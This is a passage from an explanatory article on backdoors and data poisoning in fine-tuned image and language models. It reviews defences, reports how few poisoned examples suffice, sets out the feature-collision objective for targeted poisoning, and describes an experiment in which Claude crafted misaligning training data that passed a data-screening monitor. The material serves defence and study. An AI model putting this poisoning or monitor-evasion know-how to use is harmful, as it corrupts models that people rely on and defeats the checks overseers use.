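| Fine-Pruning | Removes units that clean images rarely activate | Cut attack success to 20% and accuracy to 62%; after more clean training, success rose to 48% |
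| MIMIC | Retrains the model to match a clean reference model | Cut success below 4%; after more clean training, it rose to between 7% and 47% |
| MARTINI | Reconstructs the trigger's effect and trains against it | Success was 81.5% after further clean training |
| DeDe | Rejects suspicious images | Rejected 79% to 89% of clean images |
| CLIP-Inspector | Reconstructs triggers and repairs the model; for CLIP models only | Flagged all five CLIP models and cut success to 2%, with accuracy at 95% |

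Fine-Pruning and MIMIC are worrying because they appear to work until someone trains the model again. If a firm repairs its sorter and later updates it with new photographs, the backdoor could return without any further action by the attacker. MIMIC worked best with a truly clean reference model, but a user who had one could have started from it instead. CLIP-Inspector shows that the backdoor can be found and removed, at least in CLIP, a widely used family of models trained on images with captions.

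### Why LoRA tends to keep an inherited backdoor

Full fine-tuning at least has a chance of overwriting a backdoor that the attacker didn't design to last. LoRA, on clean data, mostly leaves such a backdoor alone. The obvious explanation is that its update has too low a rank. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, argue that the update is mainly too weak and points in the wrong directions. They worked with language models that an attacker had poisoned before the user downloaded them, and they split the weights of the adapted layer into three parts:

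W′ = W_clean + W_pois + sΔW

Here ΔW is LoRA's product BA, and s is its scale, α/r. W_clean and W_pois are the parts of the frozen matrix that serve the legitimate task and the backdoor, respectively. This split is only conceptual, because nobody can identify W_pois from the downloaded file and subtract it.

The LoRA update sΔW could defeat the backdoor in two ways. It could cancel W_pois directly, but the training data contain no triggers, so minimising the loss does not push LoRA to learn this. Or it could strengthen the correct answer so much that the backdoor's push towards the wrong one no longer changes the output. Luong and Chen analyse the second way, which they call task dominance.

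Take a single layer that scores each label, and let x′ be an input with the trigger, scaled to length 1. The model resists the attack if the correct label scores higher than the attacker's label. Let *c* be the vector that subtracts the attacker's score from the correct one. The margin is then

M(s) = c·(W_pre x′) + s c·(ΔW x′)

where W_pre is the frozen matrix, W_clean and W_pois together. The first term is negative, since the backdoor works at the start. LoRA can help only through the second term.

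Write σ_pre for the spectral norm of W_pre, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input, and σ_Δ for that of ΔW. Neither term can be larger than ‖c‖ times its matrix's norm, times s in the second case, so Luong and Chen describe each one as a share of this maximum:

- ρ_bd is the backdoor's share: how much of the frozen matrix's strength pushes a triggered input towards the attacker's label.
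- ρ_cl is the share of the LoRA update's strength that supports the correct label on clean inputs.
- ρ_tr is the share that the trigger can disturb.

The useful part of the update is ρ_eff = ρ_cl − ρ_tr. Putting these together gives

M(s) ≥ ‖c‖ (s ρ_eff σ_Δ − ρ_bd σ_pre)

which is positive whenever

s > s* = (ρ_bd / ρ_eff)(σ_pre / σ_Δ)

A LoRA update must be strong enough relative to the frozen weights, which the second ratio measures, and it must point in directions that support the clean task and avoid those the trigger uses. If ρ_eff is zero or negative, the guarantee fails at every scale.

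As an illustration, suppose that ρ_bd is 0.5, ρ_eff is 0.2, and the frozen matrix is ten times as strong as the update. Then s* = (0.5 / 0.2) × 10 = 25. Luong and Chen trained LoRA with α = 16, using rank 8 on two of their models (s = 2) and rank 16 on the third (s = 1). In units of σ_Δ and leaving out the common factor ‖c‖, the backdoor's contribution is 0.5 × 10 = 5, and LoRA's opposing contribution at s = 2 is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The alternative rule s = α/√r would give about 5.7 at rank 8, which is also well below 25.

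Luong and Chen tried increasing the scale s after training as a simple defense for Meta's LLaMA model. Attack success stayed near its maximum at small and moderate scales, then dropped sharply at larger ones, as expected from the formula. But very large scales such as s = 128 also reduced accuracy on clean text, because they amplify everything in the update, including its mistakes.

Luong and Chen measured the spectral norms in two other language models, BERT and RoBERTa, and found that LoRA's updates were far weaker than the frozen weights in every layer. They plausibly suggest that this is because the poisoned model already does the user's task fairly well before fine-tuning (86% accuracy for BERT on one set of product reviews), so LoRA has little left to learn and makes only small changes. But this can't be the full explanation. Their LLaMA model scored 51% on film reviews before fine-tuning,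 about chance for a task with two answers. LoRA learned nearly the whole task, raising accuracy to 96%, yet the backdoor still worked every time, so poor alignment may matter more than having little left to learn.

None of this is about LoRA trained on poisoned data, where small updates can work in the user's favour.

### RoRA and the measured success rates

Luong and Chen's modified method, RoRA (regularized low-rank adaptation), addresses both conditions. During training, it randomly drops parts of the frozen weights' contribution, so the update has to learn more of the task. It also penalizes overlap between the update and the main directions of the frozen matrix, where the backdoor might be. After training, it rescales the update in the top three layers so its spectral norm equals that of the frozen weights.

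In the worked example, the rescaling sets s to 10, which is below 25. That is enough only if the other two changes raise ρ_eff above 0.5. Luong and Chen suppose that ρ_eff gets close to 1, which would lower s* to about 5, but they don't report measuring it.

The table gives attack success rates, in percent, after fine-tuning on clean data. The trigger is a rare string of letters, "mn". The tasks are judging whether film and product reviews are positive and whether sentences are grammatical.

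| Model | Task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Film reviews | 77.6 | 99.7 | 7.5 |
| BERT | Product reviews | 43.2 | 92.6 | 2.7 |
| BERT | Grammar | 99.6 | 100.0 | 4.9 |
| RoBERTa | Film reviews | 13.8 | 99.7 | 6.5 |
| RoBERTa | Product reviews | 46.1 | 99.9 | 7.3 |
| RoBERTa | Grammar | 99.9 | 100.0 | 5.7 |
| LLaMA | Film reviews | 33.7 | 100.0 | 2.3 |
| LLaMA | Product reviews | 99.6 | 100.0 | 4.4 |
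| LLaMA | Grammar | 100.0 | 100.0 | 30.2 |

LoRA did no better with a second trigger, the sentence "I watched this 3D movie". Across all 18 combinations of model, task and trigger, the attack success rate after LoRA never fell below 84%. Full fine-tuning did better on the reviews, though its results varied widely, but on the grammar task the attack still worked at least 98% of the time with every model and both triggers. These simple backdoors were not designed to survive full fine-tuning, so training every parameter did not guarantee protection even against an unsophisticated attacker.

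RoRA was much better than either in most cases, and its accuracy on clean text was usually close to LoRA's. It was weaker against the sentence trigger, which still worked 60% of the time with BERT and 75% with RoBERTa on the grammar task. On film reviews with RoBERTa, the trigger still worked 17% of the time after RoRA and 9% after full fine-tuning.

The comparison is also somewhat biased in RoRA's favor. Luong and Chen took the figures for LoRA and full fine-tuning from an earlier paper, but report the best of several runs for RoRA. The gap between LoRA at nearly 100% and RoRA below 10% is too large for this to explain, but the smaller differences between RoRA and full fine-tuning may be due to it.

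Choosing the dropout rate, the fraction of the frozen weights' contribution that RoRA drops, is a more practical problem. With LLaMA on film reviews, the attack succeeded 54% of the time at a rate of 0.05 and 2.3% of the time at 0.1. Luong and Chen could measure this difference because they knew the trigger, which a user wouldn't. A rate of 0.1 is a sensible default because it worked in most of their experiments, but she couldn't confirm that it had worked on her own model.

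### Whether the proof holds

The first assumption of the theorem behind s* has its inequality reversed. Luong and Chen assume that the backdoor pushes towards the attacker's label with *at least* the share ρ_bd of the frozen matrix's strength. The proof needs the push to be *at most* that share, because this upper limit lets LoRA overcome the backdoor.

The difference matters in the earlier example, where the backdoor's true share is 0.5. Since 0.5 is at least 0.1, ρ_bd = 0.1 also satisfies the stated assumption. The formula then gives s* = (0.1 / 0.2) × 10 = 5, so by the theorem the backdoor should be gone at s = 6. But the backdoor's push is still 5 in units of σ_Δ, and LoRA's guaranteed push back is only 6 × 0.2 = 1.2.

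This is easy to fix by defining ρ_bd as the backdoor's exact share, or as an upper limit on it. An upper limit of 1 is always valid because a matrix can't stretch a vector by more than its spectral norm. In the example, this conservative limit gives s* = 50. The general argument still holds, as does the conclusion that a weak update can't overcome a strong backdoor.

The repaired theorem guarantees that the correct label wins when the scale is above s*. It doesn't guarantee that the backdoor wins below s*, because the true margin can be better than the lower bound. With s = 2 and s* = 25, it is unsurprising that LoRA kept the backdoor, but the theorem doesn't prove that it had to. The evidence that it did comes from the measurements in the table.

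The theorem also describes one linear layer, while LoRA usually adapts many layers with non-linear functions between them, a limitation Luong and Chen acknowledge. It treats ΔW as fixed while s varies, which is true only when the user rescales after training. If she trains with a larger α from the start, LoRA learns a different ΔW, perhaps a smaller one, and the ratio σ_pre/σ_Δ changes too. The s* computed from one training run therefore doesn't tell her which α to choose for the next.

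### What to ask of a base model's source

The firm can't test for a trigger it doesn't know, but before training it can ask where the model came from.

A firm choosing a base model should first ask who trained it and whether the file is the one they published. Wang and colleagues point out that public platforms often lack proper vetting and hold numerous variants of the same network, which makes a harmful variant hard to spot among clean ones. If the original publisher provides a checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, the firm can use it to confirm that nobody has altered the file since it was published. A checksum gives no protection if the publisher's own file contains the backdoor.

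The firm may also want to ask whether anyone has since merged an adapter into the model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that people often merge adapters after no more than a quick check. The merged file stores only the sum of the weights, so it looks like any other model, and the firm depends on the uploader to disclose the adapter and its source.

If the documentation recommends freezing particular layers, the firm should ask why, and how training more layers would affect accuracy. The advice alone isn't suspicious, because honest publishers also give it to save computation. But the firm doesn't have to follow it, and training earlier layers than the publisher expects makes the firm harder to attack.

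How closely the model matches the firm's task also matters. A model that an unknown publisher has already prepared for sorting damaged bicycles would save the firm work, but an attacker who had anticipated the firm's task would offer the same thing. A general image model from an established publisher is less likely to carry a backdoor meant for bicycles. It could still carry one, since the attacker Jin and colleagues describe can present his model as an ordinary general-purpose one.

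The firm should also consider what the publisher could gain from a backdoor. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a publisher who plants a backdoor that later makes the fine-tuned model reveal the user's own training data. The paper reports that further clean fine-tuning didn't remove the backdoor, and that going from one pass over the data to ten made the model reveal more. This risk is serious for a hospital or law firm that fine-tunes a language model on private records and then lets outsiders use it. It is much smaller for a bicycle sorter, which can reveal little because it answers only "sound" or "damaged".

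If the answers are poor, the firm shouldn't rely on training only the last layer or a standard LoRA adapter, because both leave the suspect weights in place. Full fine-tuning is more likely to remove a backdoor but isn't reliable, and with two thousand photographs it may reduce accuracy somewhat. Since many public image models would suit this task, the easiest remedy is to pick a different one.

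## Collecting training data that may contain poison

Now suppose the bicycle firm's base model is clean and any poison arrives with the photographs. While assembling its training set, the firm needs to know roughly how many poisoned examples an attacker must insert, and how many of them it can find before training starts.

### How many poisoned examples are enough

Papers on poisoning usually report the poisoned share of the training data as a percentage. This makes large datasets look safer, because an attacker would have to plant more examples to reach the same share. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this on language models and found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the percentage.

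Their largest experiment was on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset, each made of some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. For the two smaller models, they also tried half and double the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

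The attack worked if the trigger made a model produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured this by the rise in perplexity, a number that is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise of 50 as a success. With 250 documents, the rise was above 200 for every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, but this 22-fold difference had no clear effect.

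The fine-tuning experiments are closer to the firm's position. Souly and colleagues took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that normally refuses harmful requests, and tried to make it comply whenever a request ended with a three-word trigger. Their training sets mixed ordinary instructions, harmful requests followed by refusals, and an equal number of harmful requests that contained the trigger and were followed by harmful answers. The sets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and each model saw every example once. Again, the attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, and a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference.

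They fitted a formula to these results, where *n* is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

By this formula, a 60% success rate takes about 20 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 23 in a set of 100,000. These estimates are rough, and Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same data points. The formula also can't predict a success rate above 86%, but one model trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 complied with 96% of the triggered requests. That model still refused every harmful request without the trigger, so it would have passed an ordinary safety test.

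The result also held when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface to plant a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. The backdoor's success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The harmful-request backdoor needed more poisoned examples in GPT-3.5 Turbo than in Llama, and outsiders can't tell why because OpenAI doesn't publish its fine-tuning method.

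### Why a percentage misleads

Suppose an attacker gets 100 poisoned examples into a training set. If the set also has 1,000 clean examples, 9.1% of it is poisoned. With 100,000 clean examples, 0.1% is. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the risk is about the same in both cases, so a user who judges by percentage would worry about the smaller set and wrongly ignore the larger one.

A fixed percentage is also a bad safety rule. A firm that tolerates 1% poison allows 10 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000, and the fitted formula puts the attacker's success rate there under 20%. In a set of 100,000, the same rule allows 1,000 poisoned examples, many times more than he needs. A firm that wants a bigger dataset usually has to accept more examples from strangers, which gives the attacker more chances to plant poison, while the number of poisoned examples he needs stays almost the same.

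### What changes the number

The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor is nearly constant across dataset sizes, but it varies a lot between backdoors. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* found that a backdoor became reliable at about 23 poisoned examples in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and at 15 or fewer in one with 7 billion. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed the same. *SilentCall* (2026) studied a harder behaviour, in which a trigger makes an AI agent issue a hidden call to a software tool. In 161 training runs on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, no backdoor reached a 90% success rate with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Near that boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed, and training loss did not predict it.

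These counts are for language models and don't transfer directly to a bicycle sorter. For images, Schwarzschild and colleagues found that an attack's success depends on dataset size.

Some reported counts are weaker evidence than they appear. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) added about 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, all labeled "benign", to a set of 1,000 simulated security alerts. After training, a Llama and a Qwen model both called every malicious alert from Alice benign. But both scored 82.7% on the general test, and about 86% of the alerts in the combined set were labeled "benign", so the models may have learned to call everything benign. The Qwen model scored 17.3% before fine-tuning, which is 100% minus 82.7%. This fits a model that switched from always answering "malicious" to always answering "benign".

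The user's choice of learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, also affects how many poisoned examples an attack needs. With 1,000 examples, Souly and colleagues needed 90 poisoned ones to pass 80% attack success on GPT-3.5 Turbo at the lowest learning rate they tried, but only 20 at a rate 16 times higher. A low learning rate gives some protection, though the model also learns its intended task more slowly.

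The order of the data matters even more. Souly and colleagues' attacks on Llama worked best when they shuffled the poison evenly through the training set, as most training software does by default. When the poison came first, the clean examples that followed weakened the backdoor, and after about 100,000 of them the success rate was close to zero. When the poison came last, 100 poisoned examples were enough to install the backdoor but 20 were not. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for why training on clean data first made the backdoor harder to learn. If the learning rate fell steadily towards zero, as it often does in practice, even 100 poisoned examples at the end had little effect.

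This suggests that the firm could train on strangers' photographs first and on its own last, instead of shuffling them together. None of these experiments tested this order on images, and a firm with two thousand photographs has far fewer clean examples than it took to remove the backdoor from Llama.

### Adding clean data can strengthen the poison

A firm that suspects that a few of its photographs are poisoned might take several thousand more itself and mix them in. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that this wouldn't help much, and Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can do harm. In their experiments, poisoned examples that had little effect on their own produced a backdoor once the training set also contained clean examples of the same kind.

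In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues told a Qwen model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists it wrote contained no words. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists, never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

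In subliminal learning, a model trained on another model's output picks up that model's habits from patterns that readers can't see. Lists of numbers, for example, can pass on a preference for German. In experiments so far, this has happened only when both models started from the same base model. The AI company Anthropic has warned that filtering may not stop this transfer, even in principle.

Clarke and colleagues found the same effect without subliminal learning:

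| Poisoned data | Behaviour the trigger sets off | Poisoned data alone | With clean data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 number lists, Qwen | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| 600 outdated bird names, Qwen | Answers like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that cheat on a grading test, Qwen | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| 500 handwritten digits with a white patch and the label "7", small image classifier | Reads other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

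The cheating result can't be due to extra training, because all the sets had 970 examples. The mixture contained a fifth as much poison as the purely poisoned set but had more than twice the effect. In the number-list experiment, the same amount of training on poisoned lists alone produced no German.

The digit classifier is the closest to the bicycle sorter. The poisoned images were all digits from 0 to 4, and the patch almost always made the network read those digits as 7, with or without extra clean data. The clean data did change the patch's effect on 5, 6, 8 and 9, which Clarke and colleagues had never poisoned. When they added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4, the patch started to work on these other digits too, but adding 9,000 clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered its success to 6.2%. If the sticker dealer had poisoned only photographs of racing bicycles, adding thousands of clean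 photographs of racing bicycles could teach the firm's sorter that the sticker means "sound" on any bicycle, while adding clean photographs of other types might confine the sticker's effect to racing bicycles.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. Every poisoned number list has two features, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name Michael), and either could be the reason for the German. Training favours the smallest change that fits the data, and the task is a much larger feature than a name, so the model attributes German to the task. It then speaks English in ordinary conversation, where there are no lists to continue. Clean lists without German show that the task isn't the reason, which leaves the name. The share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out is

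L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, *q* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones, and *a* and *c* stand for training's resistance to blaming the task and the trigger. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. With 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples, L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 76%.

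They chose the constants for illustration, so the closeness of 76% to the measured 72% is little evidence for the formula. The formula also doesn't explain why 50,000 poisoned lists, with no clean data, were enough to teach German to one of Google's Gemma models. It does capture the role of matching. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean lists with general instructions, which correspond to a *q* near zero, the German disappeared.

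These results seem to conflict with Souly and colleagues' finding that clean data makes little difference. The likely reason is that all of their fine-tuning sets already contained clean examples of the same kind as the poisoned ones but without the trigger. These were harmful requests followed by refusals for the harmful-request backdoor, and ordinary questions with English answers for the language-switching backdoor. The model could therefore always learn from this contrast to connect the behaviour to the trigger, and more clean data added little.

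Mixing in clean data is therefore not a dependable remedy. The most natural clean data to add is more photographs of the same kind, and these strengthened the backdoor. Clean data can also hide a problem. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that misbehave broadly after training on one narrow kind of bad example. Common remedies, including mixing in harmless data, made the models look better on standard tests, but the bad behaviour could return when a prompt resembled the original training data.

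Clarke and colleagues' evidence is limited because they made the poison themselves and tested only two small language models and a digit classifier. The effect also appeared only above a minimum number of poisoned examples, about 500 lists for Qwen. When poison made up a very small share of the data, adding more clean data weakened the backdoor again. The firm still needs clean photographs to train a good sorter, but it shouldn't rely on them to counteract poison.

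### Checking sources and looking at examples

The firm can do the easiest screening before anyone looks at a photograph, by recording who sent each one, limiting how many it accepts from each seller and leaving out sellers it can't identify. If it later finds a poisoned photograph, it can use the record to remove everything else from the same seller. The firm still needs these checks if it buys data from a contractor. Souly and colleagues point out that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who write fine-tuning data, though they add that few people have studied how practical this is.

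Human review works well against wrong labels like the sticker dealer's, and a careful reader could have caught Karlsen and Eilertsen's mislabelled alerts. Reviewers can check two thousand photographs one by one, but for a set of 100,000 they would probably look at a sample. If 100 examples are recognisably poisoned and reviewers check a random 5% of the set, they have a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one. However, they will see only about five, and the others will stay in the training set unless reviewers check the rest of it.

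A reviewer finds nothing to correct in clean-label poison, such as the cracked-frame seller's altered photograph. Clarke and colleagues' number lists are a more extreme case. The researchers kept only correctly formatted lists and removed numbers with strong cultural associations, such as 13 and 666, but the model still learned German from the remaining lists.

Removing the name from every example did stop the backdoor. In nine versions of the number-list experiment, this brought the rate of German answers to zero, even where it had been above 90%. Clarke and colleagues suggest that people who combine data from several sources could remove features that identify the source, such as unique templates or tags, but they haven't tested this. Similarly, the firm could crop out backgrounds and delete watermarks, though it couldn't easily remove a trigger on the bicycle itself.

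### Statistical filters

A statistical filter looks for examples that a network processes differently from the rest. Spectral signatures, one of the older methods, computes the features of every example in a category and finds the direction in which they vary most. It then discards the examples furthest out along that direction, assuming that poisoned examples share something unusual.

How well filtering works depends on the attack. *RPP* (2026), which proposes a newer detector, compares older filters on ten attacks against image classifiers. One of these filters, spectral signatures, found 93.1% of the poisoned images in a BadNets attack, which uses a visible patch and wrong labels, but only 12.1% in Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor. It wrongly flagged 5.6% of the clean images in the BadNets test and 8.5% in the Narcissus test.

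Suppose that 100 of the firm's 2,000 photographs are poisoned. Against BadNets, the filter would remove 93 of them and about 106 good photographs, leaving seven poisoned ones. Against Narcissus, it would remove 12 poisoned photographs and about 160 good ones, leaving 88 poisoned. The attack depends on the number of poisoned photographs that remain, so an attacker can still succeed against a filter that catches 93% of them if he plants enough. To have 50 left, he would need to plant about 725.

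### GradSentry

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for language models that scores each example separately. Many earlier filters group examples into clusters and discard the suspicious cluster, which works badly when poisoned examples are very few or in the majority.

GradSentry uses the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that an example would make to each weight in training. It computes the gradient for one example at a time and only for the output layer, the matrix that turns the model's internal vector into a score for every token it could produce next. The gradient is then a matrix too, and its singular values, together called its spectrum, measure how strongly it acts in each of a set of perpendicular directions. GradSentry takes the 16 largest, divides each by their sum to get shares p₁ to p₁₆, and computes the normalised entropy

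H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16

H is 0 if one direction has the whole total and 1 if all 16 have equal shares. If one direction has 85% and the other 15 have 1% each, H is about 0.30.

In Zhao and colleagues' tests, poisoned examples had higher entropy than clean ones. GradSentry plots the entropy scores of the whole dataset, which usually form two humps, and discards every example above the lowest point between them. If there are no two clear humps, it uses a cut-off of 0.7.

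The main tests used Llama-2-7B and four question-answering datasets with 3,401 to 5,000 training examples each, a tenth of them poisoned. The triggers were rare tokens, a fixed sentence, words spread over several parts of the prompt, and a biblical writing style. Without a defence, the backdoors worked between 50% and 99.5% of the time. GradSentry removed every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, so the backdoors never worked. The results were the same with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, and the filter took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example.

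The filter also removed some clean data. On the WebQA dataset, nearly half of the discarded examples were clean. When Zhao and colleagues ran the filter on four datasets with no poison, it kept 89% of WebQA and more than 99% of each of the other three. Two clustering filters kept 79% and 73% on average.

The choice of layer mattered a great deal. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of poison found with the share of discarded examples that were poisoned. The last column uses the best possible cut-off, which a real user couldn't know.

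| Where GradSentry computes the gradient | F1 with the automatic cut-off | F1 with the best cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Best of the late attention matrices | 98.9 | 99.1 |
| Best of the late feed-forward matrices | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| Best of the middle feed-forward matrices | 18.2 | 95.4 |
| Best of the LoRA adapter matrices | 25.0 | 66.6 |

With a tenth of the data poisoned, a filter that discards everything scores 18.2, so the automatic cut-off was useless on the middle layers. Because the adapters gave weak results, a LoRA user shouldn't inspect only the weights she is training. She can screen the data using the gradient of the output layer and still keep that layer frozen during training.

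Zhao and colleagues think that poisoned examples score higher because they must both preserve the normal task and teach a link between trigger and response, which spreads the gradient over more directions. A simpler explanation may be that GradSentry is partly detecting longer answers. The gradient of the output layer is a sum with one term for each token the model has to predict, and each term acts in only one direction. The gradient for a three-token answer therefore has at most three non-zero singular values, and H can't exceed log 3 / log 16, or 0.40. Every attack in the tests made the answer longer by adding the same phrase, an invitation to click a link, to the end.

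If so, the results are weak evidence about backdoors that change an answer without lengthening it. The bicycle sorter certainly has this problem because it gives each photograph one label. The gradient of its last layer therefore has a single term, and H is zero for clean and poisoned photographs alike, so the firm would need a different filter.

Zhao and colleagues also tested GradSentry against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows how the filter works. To try to make the gradient look normal, they put harmless sentences before the question and kept the first 50% or 70% of the correct answer before the malicious phrase. GradSentry still found every poisoned example, but the attack kept the malicious phrase, which is probably what makes the poison detectable. A stronger attacker could search for poisoned text that lowers the entropy score directly. Zhao and colleagues say they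 haven't tested this, and they claim robustness only against the attack they tried.

### What passing a screen means

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic asked Claude, the company's language model, for fine-tuning examples that would misalign a small experimental model but pass a monitor much like those Anthropic runs on its own training data. They let Claude practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

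The researchers deliberately gave the attacker an advantage. Few attackers can test their data against the defender's own monitor as often as they like, and Anthropic describes the monitor as one of several defences. The result is still a warning for anyone who screens data with a public filter, since an attacker can download the filter and practise against it in private. The firm can at least avoid helping attackers if it doesn't tell sellers which photographs its filter rejected.

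A filter's detection rate therefore measures how well it catches the attacks its makers tested. Screening can remove crude poison and force the attacker to plant more examples or work harder on each one. It can't certify that a dataset is clean, because an example can pass every check and still poison the model in training. Clarke and colleagues also found that the effect can depend on the other data, so the firm can't clear a suspicious batch by training a test model on that batch alone.

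A limit on submissions per seller gives a guarantee that holds however well the attacker hides the poison. If the firm verifies its sellers and accepts at most five photographs from each, an attacker who wants 50 poisoned photographs in the training set needs ten verified accounts, whether the set has two thousand photographs or two hundred thousand. But the limit offers little protection against an attack that needs only a few photographs, as some targeted attacks do when the user trains only the last layer.

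## How many layers to train when an attacker targets particular predictions

A limit on submissions hinders an attacker who needs fifty photographs, but the cracked-frame seller may need only one. If the firm trains just the last layer, the features he computes from the public extractor are exactly the ones that layer will receive. If the firm also trains earlier layers, the features shift during training and his calculation becomes outdated. Training more layers therefore makes targeted poisoning harder, though the size of the effect is less certain than the best-known experiments suggest.

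### Feature collision

A photograph has hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and a network like InceptionV3 reduces them to 2,048 features, so images that look different can have nearly the same features. Shafahi and colleagues deliberately search for such matches.

The attacker starts with a target image *t*, which he wants the model to get wrong, and a base image *b* from the category he wants as the answer. For the seller, *t* is the photograph of his cracked frame and *b* is a photograph of a good bicycle. He then searches for the image *x* that minimises

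‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f(x) is the vector of features. The first term pulls the features towards those of the cracked frame. The second keeps the pixels close to the good bicycle, so that an employee labels the result "sound", and β sets the balance between the two.

The search starts at the original photograph *b* and repeats two steps. First, the attacker moves the image a small distance λ in the direction that lowers the first term, which gives an image x̂. Then he replaces x̂ with a weighted average of x̂ and *b*, (x̂ + λβb)/(1 + λβ). With λβ = 0.25, for example, the second step moves the image a fifth of the way back to *b*.

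### A worked case with two features

Suppose the frozen extractor gives only two features. The firm has one photograph of a damaged bicycle, with features (1, 0) and label +1, and one of an undamaged bicycle, with features (−1, 0) and label −1. The last layer computes the score w·f(x), and a positive score means "damaged". The smallest weights that reproduce both labels exactly are w = (1, 0). The seller's cracked frame has features (1, 1), so it scores +1 and the sorter correctly classifies it as damaged.

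Now the seller uploads a photograph of a good bicycle that he has altered until its features are also (1, 1). An employee labels it "sound" (−1). The weights must now satisfy w₁ = 1 and w₁ + w₂ = −1, so w = (1, −2). The cracked frame scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the sorter classifies it as sound.

The decision boundary, the line where the score is zero, is always perpendicular to *w*, and it has turned by about 63 degrees. The model still correctly classifies both of the firm's original photographs and any damaged bicycle whose second feature is less than half its first. If the second feature is small in ordinary photographs, accuracy on the firm's test will barely change.

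More clean photographs don't help here. A hundred copies of each original would leave the weights at (1, −2), which already fit every label. A training rule that doesn't require a perfect fit helps a little. If the firm minimises the sum of squared errors plus 2‖w‖², with a hundred photographs at each of the two original points and one poison, the cracked frame scores about 0.32 and stays "damaged". With three poisons it scores −0.21 and becomes "sound".

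### One poison against a last layer

Shafahi and colleagues ran the same attack on a real network. They froze all of InceptionV3 except its last layer and trained that layer to tell dogs from fish, using 900 images of each. Then, for each of 1,099 test images, they made one poison image targeting it and retrained the last layer from random weights.

The attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials. The median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%, and accuracy on the other test images, which was 99.5% without poison, fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and 0.4 at worst. An earlier method had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. The success rate was still 100% when the attackers changed each pixel by at most 2 on a scale of 255, which nobody would notice.

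The boundary turned by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first pass over the data. A firm that stops training early would therefore gain little.

Shafahi and colleagues warn that a 100% attack success rate is not generally achievable. They attribute their result to having more trainable weights (2,048) than training examples (1,801 with the poison), so the last layer can fit every label, however odd. The bicycle firm would also have more weights than examples if it used 2,048 features and two thousand photographs.

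Another of their experiments suggests that a few hundred more photographs would not fix this. They added 900 cats, and the attack still succeeded on all 100 targets they tried. They explain this by comparing the last layer's 2,048 × 3 = 6,144 weights with the 2,700 training examples, but that comparison overstates how freely the layer can fit the data. The right category has to beat two others for each image, which makes 5,400 conditions, and only the differences between the three sets of weights matter, which leaves 4,096 free numbers. A perfect fit was therefore no longer guaranteed, yet one poison was still enough. The attack probably worked because the clean images were easy to separate, which left the last layer plenty of room to fit one unusual example.

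### What changes when every layer trains

For full fine-tuning, Shafahi and colleagues switched to a small version of AlexNet, an older image network, and to CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny images in ten categories. They started from weights trained on CIFAR-10 and trained all the layers for ten more passes with the poison included. The attack failed with a single poison image, a frog whose features matched an airplane's.

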